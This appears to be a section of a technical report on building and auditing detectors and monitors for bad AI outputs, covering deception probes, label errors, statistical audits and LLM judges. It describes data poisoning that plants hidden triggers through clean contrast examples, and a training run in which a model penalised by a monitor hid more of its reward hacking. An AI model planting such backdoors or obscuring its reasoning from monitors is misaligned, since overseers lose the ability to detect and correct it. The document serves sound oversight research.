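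*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives less reason for optimism about a single detector. The best universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108, but this choice used the test results, which an engineer would not have. In further experiments with artificial data, an engineer who knew the type of deception in advance could apparently get a similar gain. The choice of the two contrasting instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation between probes.

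These two results are compatible if generalizing across styles is easier than generalizing across types of deception. Kumar's remedy works when engineers can produce examples that vary in the right way. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define the threats that worry them and use a probe for each, which is sensible for known threats but does not help with types of deception nobody has thought of. In the opening example, the uncheckable 70% could include both new styles and new types of deception.

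### Training monitors on neighbouring tasks

Labels from a related task can partly make up for missing labels on the target task. In 2026 experiments with Qwen3 models, researchers trained monitors to answer "1" or "0" on one of three tasks: judging film reviews, recognising requests for help with chemical harm, or recognising requests for help with cyber attacks. The chemical and cyber datasets each had 50,000 artificial conversations. The researchers then tested the monitors on two quite different tasks: deciding whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody had requested, and noticing when a model answering a biology question was also covertly working on a mathematics problem.

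Training on cyber attacks, the closest of the three tasks to the target, closed much of the gap between an untrained monitor and one trained on the target task. It also helped when some target labels were available. The researchers kept the number of labelled agent transcripts fixed and added more and more conversations about cyber attacks. The monitor was still improving on the target task when these conversations outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1, so the added data had not limited it to detecting cyber attacks.

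A monitor trained only on cyber attacks also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, even though its instructions covered only cyber attacks. When asked instead whether the user was French, it still flagged cyber attacks. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems and preserved most of the benefit.

For oversight, this suggests collecting trusted labels in neighbouring areas that people can still judge, rather than more labels of the same kind. But the target tasks had correct labels, as in the easy-to-hard studies, so the benefit may not extend to cases that nobody can judge.

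### Mistakes and tampering inside the trusted set

Trusted sets can also contain wrong labels. METR estimates that 6% of the labels on the unchecked transcripts in its MALT dataset are wrong, which is about 490 of 8,229. MALT has only 103 examples of natural reward hacking, so even a low error rate in the larger class can produce far more mislabelled cases than there are correctly labelled bad ones. A detector trained on the whole dataset might learn that some misbehaviour is normal. METR therefore reports its results only on the checked transcripts.

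Deliberate tampering can do more harm than random mistakes because an attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. In the functional attribution test described earlier, contamination did the most damage when it matched the attack that the method had to detect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding correctly labelled examples can strengthen the effect of contamination.

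Their experiment with images is the closest to a detector. They took a small network that could already classify handwritten digits and trained it further on two groups of images:

- 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, with a small white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7"
- 2,000 images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, without that patch and with correct labels.

They then put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified only 9.8% of these as 7. When they repeated the training with 9,000 additional correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4, without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase did not come from simply having more data.

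In the original training data, every image of a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 has both the patch and the label "7". The network can learn to label these digits "7" without using the patch. The clean images rule this out, because they show the same digits with other labels. Only the patch then explains the label "7", so the network also predicts "7" when the patch appears on digits that the attacker did not alter.

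Here the clean examples lead the learner to the attacker's rule, in the same way that a good trusted set is supposed to help it choose between rules. For code, the patch could be an unusual comment on broken programs that people checking by hand have wrongly labelled "good". Adding correctly labelled broken programs without the comment might teach a detector that the comment means "good", even on long programs.

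Clarke and colleagues found the effect in language models too. They instructed a Qwen3-8B model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists it produced contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

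They explain this with a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones, and let m measure how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m·n_c)).

The constant a describes how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task, and c describes how hard it is to link it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a small part of a prompt. With their values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples are added. These results are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the similarity is not independent evidence for the formula. The formula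 also does not explain why very many poisoned examples can be enough without clean data, as happened with a Gemma model.

The smallest language dataset in the experiments had 970 examples. Its poisoned examples showed a model exploiting flawed grading criteria, with a prompt that told it only to pass the grading. After training on poisoned examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When 20% of the examples (nearly 200) were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. An attacker would struggle to get that many poisoned examples into a trusted set of ordinary size if people check every case by hand. The 100,000 untrusted examples are an easier target, and clean trusted examples of the same kind could then provide the contrast with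 the poisoned ones.

The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data for the effect to appear. Replacing the ordinary number lists with general instructions produced no German answers. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models, mostly with a method that trains only a few added weights, and did not test detectors for bad outputs. But their results show that testing one batch of data on its own, as an audit might, can miss an effect that appears only after someone combines it with another batch.

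### Training a model against a detector

A developer who has a detector may be tempted to use it in training by penalising the model for every output the detector flags. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving well, or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Gray Swan similarly notes that a model can learn to pass a test without doing the task.

In the opening example, 435 of the 1,000 bad outputs escaped, and only 15 of those were checkable. If training shifted the model's bad outputs to the same mix as those that escaped, about 97% of them would be uncheckable, and the detector's recall would fall from 56.5% to 42%. It would still catch 95% of the bad outputs in the old held-back examples. Recall could fall below 42% if further training favoured the uncheckable outputs that the detector is worst at catching.

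The training may still be worthwhile if it makes the model misbehave less. With a recall of 42%, fewer bad outputs escape detection than before if their total falls by about a quarter, from 1,000 to below 750. But the developer cannot easily confirm such a fall, because a drop in flags could equally mean that the detector is missing more bad outputs.

Google observed a shift of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for reward hacking had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

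A detector that caught exactly the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have had a recall of 88.8% at the start of this run and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features that indicate them did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number missed would have risen from 11 to 46. Nobody could have seen this change from examples collected at the start.

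In a comparable run where the penalty was set without access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although there was only one small run of each type. Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

A developer who does train against a monitor may be able to limit the damage by adding a reward for reasoning that carries information about the model's outputs, measured by the mutual information between the two. This reward requires no labels, and in several test environments it prevented models trained against a monitor from obscuring their reasoning.

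## Can a bad trusted set be noticed before it does harm?

An engineer can look for problems with a trusted set by comparing new inputs with the trusted ones, or by having people judge some of the new outputs. Comparing inputs takes little work and can show that the classifier faces unfamiliar cases, but the engineer needs new labels from people to measure how often it gets those cases wrong.

### Tests on unlabelled inputs

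The simplest test is to train a classifier to tell trusted inputs from new ones. If it does better than chance on held-out inputs, the two distributions differ. In the running example, the classifier would succeed at once because the new programs are longer. But a detector might work well on longer programs, so this difference alone is not a reason to stop using it.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test called the Detectron to find shifts that could make a classifier less accurate. It checks whether classifiers that fit the trusted data equally well can give different answers on the new cases:

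1. Train a second classifier to match the trusted labels and to contradict the detector on a small batch of new cases. In a batch of m cases, each contradiction counts for only 1/(m + 1) of a trusted label, so contradicting the detector on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more trusted case right.
2. Remove the new cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Stop after five classifiers. The disagreement rate is the share of the batch removed.
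3. Do the same with 100 batches of held-back trusted cases. Raise an alarm if the rate for the new batch is higher than for 95% of these.

A variant replaces the disagreement rate with the uncertainty of the classifiers' average prediction. The table shows how often this variant detected a real shift, with the best earlier method in brackets. All the methods had a false alarm rate of 5%.

| New cases come from | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
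|---|---|---|---|
| A newer set of photographs resembling CIFAR-10 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

Accuracy fell in all three cases, so these results do not show how often the Detectron raises an alarm over a harmless change. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* with a related test, D3M. It compares a classifier's answers with those of many random variations of its last layer, so it needs neither the training data nor further training once the classifier is in use. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where accuracy had hardly changed. It was less consistent with small batches. With 20 heart patients, it detected the shift 25% of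 the time on average, compared with 57% for the disagreement version of the Detectron.

An alarm from the Detectron means that the trusted labels don't settle the answers on the new cases. The detector's answers may still be right. In the running example, an alarm would add little to what the engineer already knows from the proof about rules f and g. The test would be more useful for a less obvious change, such as a new AI model writing programs of the usual length. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the test can miss harmful shifts, depending on the family of classifiers it uses. If all of these classifiers overlook the same kind of bug, they will agree with the detector and there will be no alarm.

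No test on unlabelled inputs can detect a change in the correct label for the same input. If an update to a software library breaks programs that used to work, for example, their correct labels change but their text does not. Label shift estimation also uses unlabelled data, but it must assume that the inputs within each class still look the same.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

A detector can also refuse to classify some cases and send them to people. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove that a classifier allowed to abstain can have a guaranteed low error rate on any new distribution, even one that an adversary chose. Their algorithm, Rejectron, inspired the Detectron. It works as follows:

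1. Train a classifier h on the trusted labels.
2. Search for another classifier that agrees with h on all the trusted cases but contradicts it on more than a share ε of the unlabelled new cases.
3. Abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the remaining cases. Stop when no such classifier exists.

The proof assumes that the true rule is one of the classifiers in the search and that h fits the trusted labels perfectly. Suppose h did not abstain and was wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new cases. The true rule would agree with h on the trusted cases and contradict it on those new ones, so the search would not have stopped.

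Let n be the number of trusted cases and also the number of unlabelled new ones. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the classifiers in the search can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier makes mistakes on at most 2ε of the new distribution and abstains on at most ε of the trusted one, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

A linear classifier with nine features has d = 10. To guarantee at most 10% errors and 5% abstentions with 95% probability, the formula requires about 440,000 trusted labels and as many unlabelled cases. With 1,000 of each, the bound on the error is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for some families of classifiers, no algorithm can make the sum of errors and abstentions shrink faster than √(d/n).

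The unlabelled cases are essential because an adversary who finds a single mistake can repeat it. In one experiment, the adversary took one misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and made 3,000 copies, changing a single pixel imperceptibly in each. *Beyond Perturbations* reports that SelectiveNet, which decides when to abstain without looking at the new cases, had an error rate of 76.78% on the resulting test set. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones could reject the copies because so many nearly identical images stood out as a group.

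The guarantee directly limits abstentions only on the trusted distribution. The share of new cases on which the detector abstains is at most ε plus the total variation distance between the trusted and new distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If 90% of next month's submissions resemble the trusted ones and 10% are of a new kind, the detector abstains on at most 10% plus ε. If the trusted programs are all short and the new ones all long, the distance is 1, so the detector could abstain on every new program and still meet the guarantee.

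Imperfect classifiers make the trade-off worse. If the best available rule is wrong on 2% of cases in both distributions, no method can guarantee that errors and abstentions both stay below 5%. The guarantee also holds only if the correct labelling rule has not changed, so it would not cover the library update.

In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that rejecting a whole batch when it looks too unfamiliar is computationally equivalent to choosing individual cases to reject, if nothing is known about the distributions. An efficient algorithm for either task, even one limited to linear classifiers, would solve a long-standing open problem in learning theory. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends Rejectron's approach to sequences of actions.

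### Auditing a random sample

To measure a detector's errors on new cases, engineers need correct labels for some of those cases. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives the example of a clothing-image classifier that must also handle images rotated by 20 degrees. Labels for upright images alone, however many, were not enough to estimate its errors to the required precision, but labels for some upright and some rotated images were.

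A random audit selects outputs from the target distribution by chance and has people judge them. The share of bad outputs in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the share overall, whatever the trusted set looked like. The detector can make this estimate more precise. Let Y be 1 for a bad output and 0 for a good one, and let f(X) be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not. Then

E[Y] = E[f(X)] − E[f(X) − Y].

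The first average on the right needs no labels, so engineers can measure it on all N outputs. The second is the detector's average error, which they can estimate from the n audited outputs. This gives the estimator

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃_i) − (1/n) Σ [f(x_i) − y_i],

where the first sum runs over the large set and the second over the audited sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, generalise it to many other statistical quantities. Survey statisticians already knew this version as the difference estimator.

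For example, 20% of the 60,000 long submissions that passed their tests are bad. The detector from the first section flags 75% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, or 23% of the total. In a typical audit of 1,000, people find 200 bad submissions and the detector flags 230, so it overestimates the bad share by 3 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 23% gives an estimate of 20%.

If the two samples are independent, the variance is

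Var(θ̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(f − Y)/n.

Here N is large, so the second term matters most. It is small if the detector is usually right. The 95% margin of error is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the audit alone. A detector that caught 95% of the bad submissions and flagged 1% of the good ones would reduce the margin to 0.9 points. Auditing alone would need about 7,700 audits to reach the same margin.

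A refinement called PPI++ gives the detector's answers a weight λ:

θ̂ = (average of Y in the audit) + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in the audit).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the detector, and λ = 1 gives the original estimator. The best weight in this example is about 0.58, which reduces the margin to 2.0 points. Inverting the detector's error rates, as in label shift estimation, gives a margin of 3.2 points with the same 1,000 labels, which is worse than ignoring the detector. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples and yes-or-no labels, no estimator that relies only on these assumptions has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight.

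### When the audited sample is not random

If the labelled cases come from a trusted distribution P_T instead of the target distribution, the original estimator has a bias of

E[θ̂] − θ = E_target[f − Y] − E_T[f − Y].

This is the difference between the detector's average errors on the two distributions. Suppose an engineer uses the 1,000 short programs, of which 200 are bad, and the detector catches 95% of the bad ones and flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 230 programs, so its average error is again 3 points. Among the long submissions, it still flags 5% of the good ones but catches only 40% of the bad ones, so it flags 12% in total. The estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%, but the true share of bad submissions is 20%. The 95% margin is only 1.4 points, and checking more short programs would narrow it without correcting the estimate.

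*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists random labelling from a single population among the core assumptions of prediction-powered inference. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that the standard method does not allow for covariate shift or for labels that are missing because of earlier decisions. Both occur if people check only the outputs that an older detector flagged. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to covariate shift but, like other weighting methods, it would not help an engineer who has only short programs.

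### Correcting model-based judges

Many developers now use language models to judge other models' outputs, and prediction-powered estimators can correct the judges' average errors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested such corrections in about 3.68 million simulated comparisons where there was no real difference. The corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate even when the judge had several biases at once, but uncorrected tests did not. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels because the correction can perform poorly with very few.

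An uncorrected judge can be heavily biased. Developers often put a few labelled examples in a judge's prompt, and these act as a tiny trusted set. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed accepted answers raised a model's measured accuracy on a question-answering benchmark by 26.8 percentage points, although the model's answers had not changed. Examples that mostly showed rejected answers caused no comparable fall. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make individual judgements reliable.

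*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and reusing them for another model can produce badly wrong estimates. The relevant measure of a judge is Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 50% of wrong ones has J = 0.4. The label shift formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in the judge's error rates between the two models.

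Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. An estimate that used the same judge error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++ with separate human labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but too large.

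A clear difference in J between two models is a reason not to share error rates between them, but sharing can mislead even when no clear difference appears. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. Estimates using shared error rates still put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with another. Checking whether J differs also requires human labels for both models, which reduces the amount of labelling that sharing saves.

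### When bad outputs are rare

If 1% of outputs are bad, a random audit of 1,000 will find about 10 bad ones. If the detector caught 6 of them, its estimated recall is 60%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 31% to 83%. Reducing the margin of error to five percentage points would require about 370 bad outputs, or about 37,000 random audits.

Stratified auditing splits the outputs into groups, takes a random sample from each, and samples more heavily where bad outputs are common. The table shows how an engineer might divide 1,000 audits among 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad. The detector flags 60% of the bad outputs and 2% of the good ones.

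| Group | Outputs | Bad outputs | Audits | Bad outputs expected in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,580 | 600 | 150 | 35 |
| Next highest scores | 5,000 | 300 | 250 | 15 |
| All others | 92,420 | 100 | 600 | 0.6 |

The audit now finds about 50 bad outputs instead of 10. Each must be weighted by the number of outputs it represents, which is 2,580 / 150 ≈ 17 for a flagged output and 154 for one from the last group. The standard error of the estimated recall falls from about 15 to 9 percentage points. Auditing outputs at random would take about 2,700 audits to reach the same precision.

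That calculation uses an optimistic rate for the last group. The 600 audits there have about a 52% chance of finding no bad outputs, and that result would still be compatible with a rate of up to 0.5%. At 0.5%, the process would miss about 460 bad outputs instead of 100, and recall would be 44% instead of 60%.

An unrepresentative trusted set makes stratification less useful. Bad outputs unlike any in the trusted set may get low scores from the detector and end up in the last group, which the engineer audits least. Random sampling within each group still gives an unbiased estimate of the number of bad outputs, but the estimate is less precise. Grouping by something other than the detector's score, such as program length or the model that wrote the program, may put more of these outputs into a group that the engineer can sample heavily.

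### When the auditors are wrong or cannot tell

All of this assumes that auditors can recognise a bad output. Suppose they audit 1,000 random outputs, find 9 bad and 891 good, and cannot judge the other 100. The share of bad outputs in that sample could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. A larger audit would not narrow this range, because auditors would also be unable to judge about 10% of the additional outputs. The audit does at least measure the share of outputs they cannot judge. For the detector with 56.5% recall, it would have revealed the uncheckable outputs that were missing from the held-back trusted examples.

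Auditors who guess when they are unsure can hide a bad trusted set, because a detector trained on similar judgements will make the same mistakes and appear to be correct. More audits of the same kind would not reveal these mistakes. Auditors would have to spend much longer on each output or find better evidence about what it did.

Labels can also be wrong for cases that people can judge. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for errors in the test sets of ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a random sample of the flagged labels. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The figure for ImageNet was about 6%, but the estimate rose to nearly 20% when experts also examined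 images that the algorithm had not flagged.

Correcting the known errors left the ranking of 34 models on the whole ImageNet benchmark largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, however, NASNet fell from 1st place under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned some of the systematic labelling errors. The researchers estimate that if mislabelled images with a clear correct label made up 9% of the benchmark instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 in true accuracy, although ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

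Such a reversal is more likely when bad outputs are rare. Suppose an audit of 1,000 outputs includes 10 bad ones, and the auditors also wrongly label 10 good ones "bad". Detector A catches 6 of the bad outputs and flags none of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is 6 out of 20, or 30%. Detector B, which has learned the auditors' mistakes, catches 5 of the bad outputs and flags 9 of the mislabelled ones, so its measured recall is 14 out of 20, or 70%. An engineer going by measured recall would choose B, although A is better.

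A second review of the 20 outputs labelled "bad" would correct this comparison with little effort. Bad outputs that the auditors labelled "good" are harder to find because they are scattered among the other 980. Reviewing outputs on which the detector and the auditors disagree would find some of them, but not the ones that both missed.
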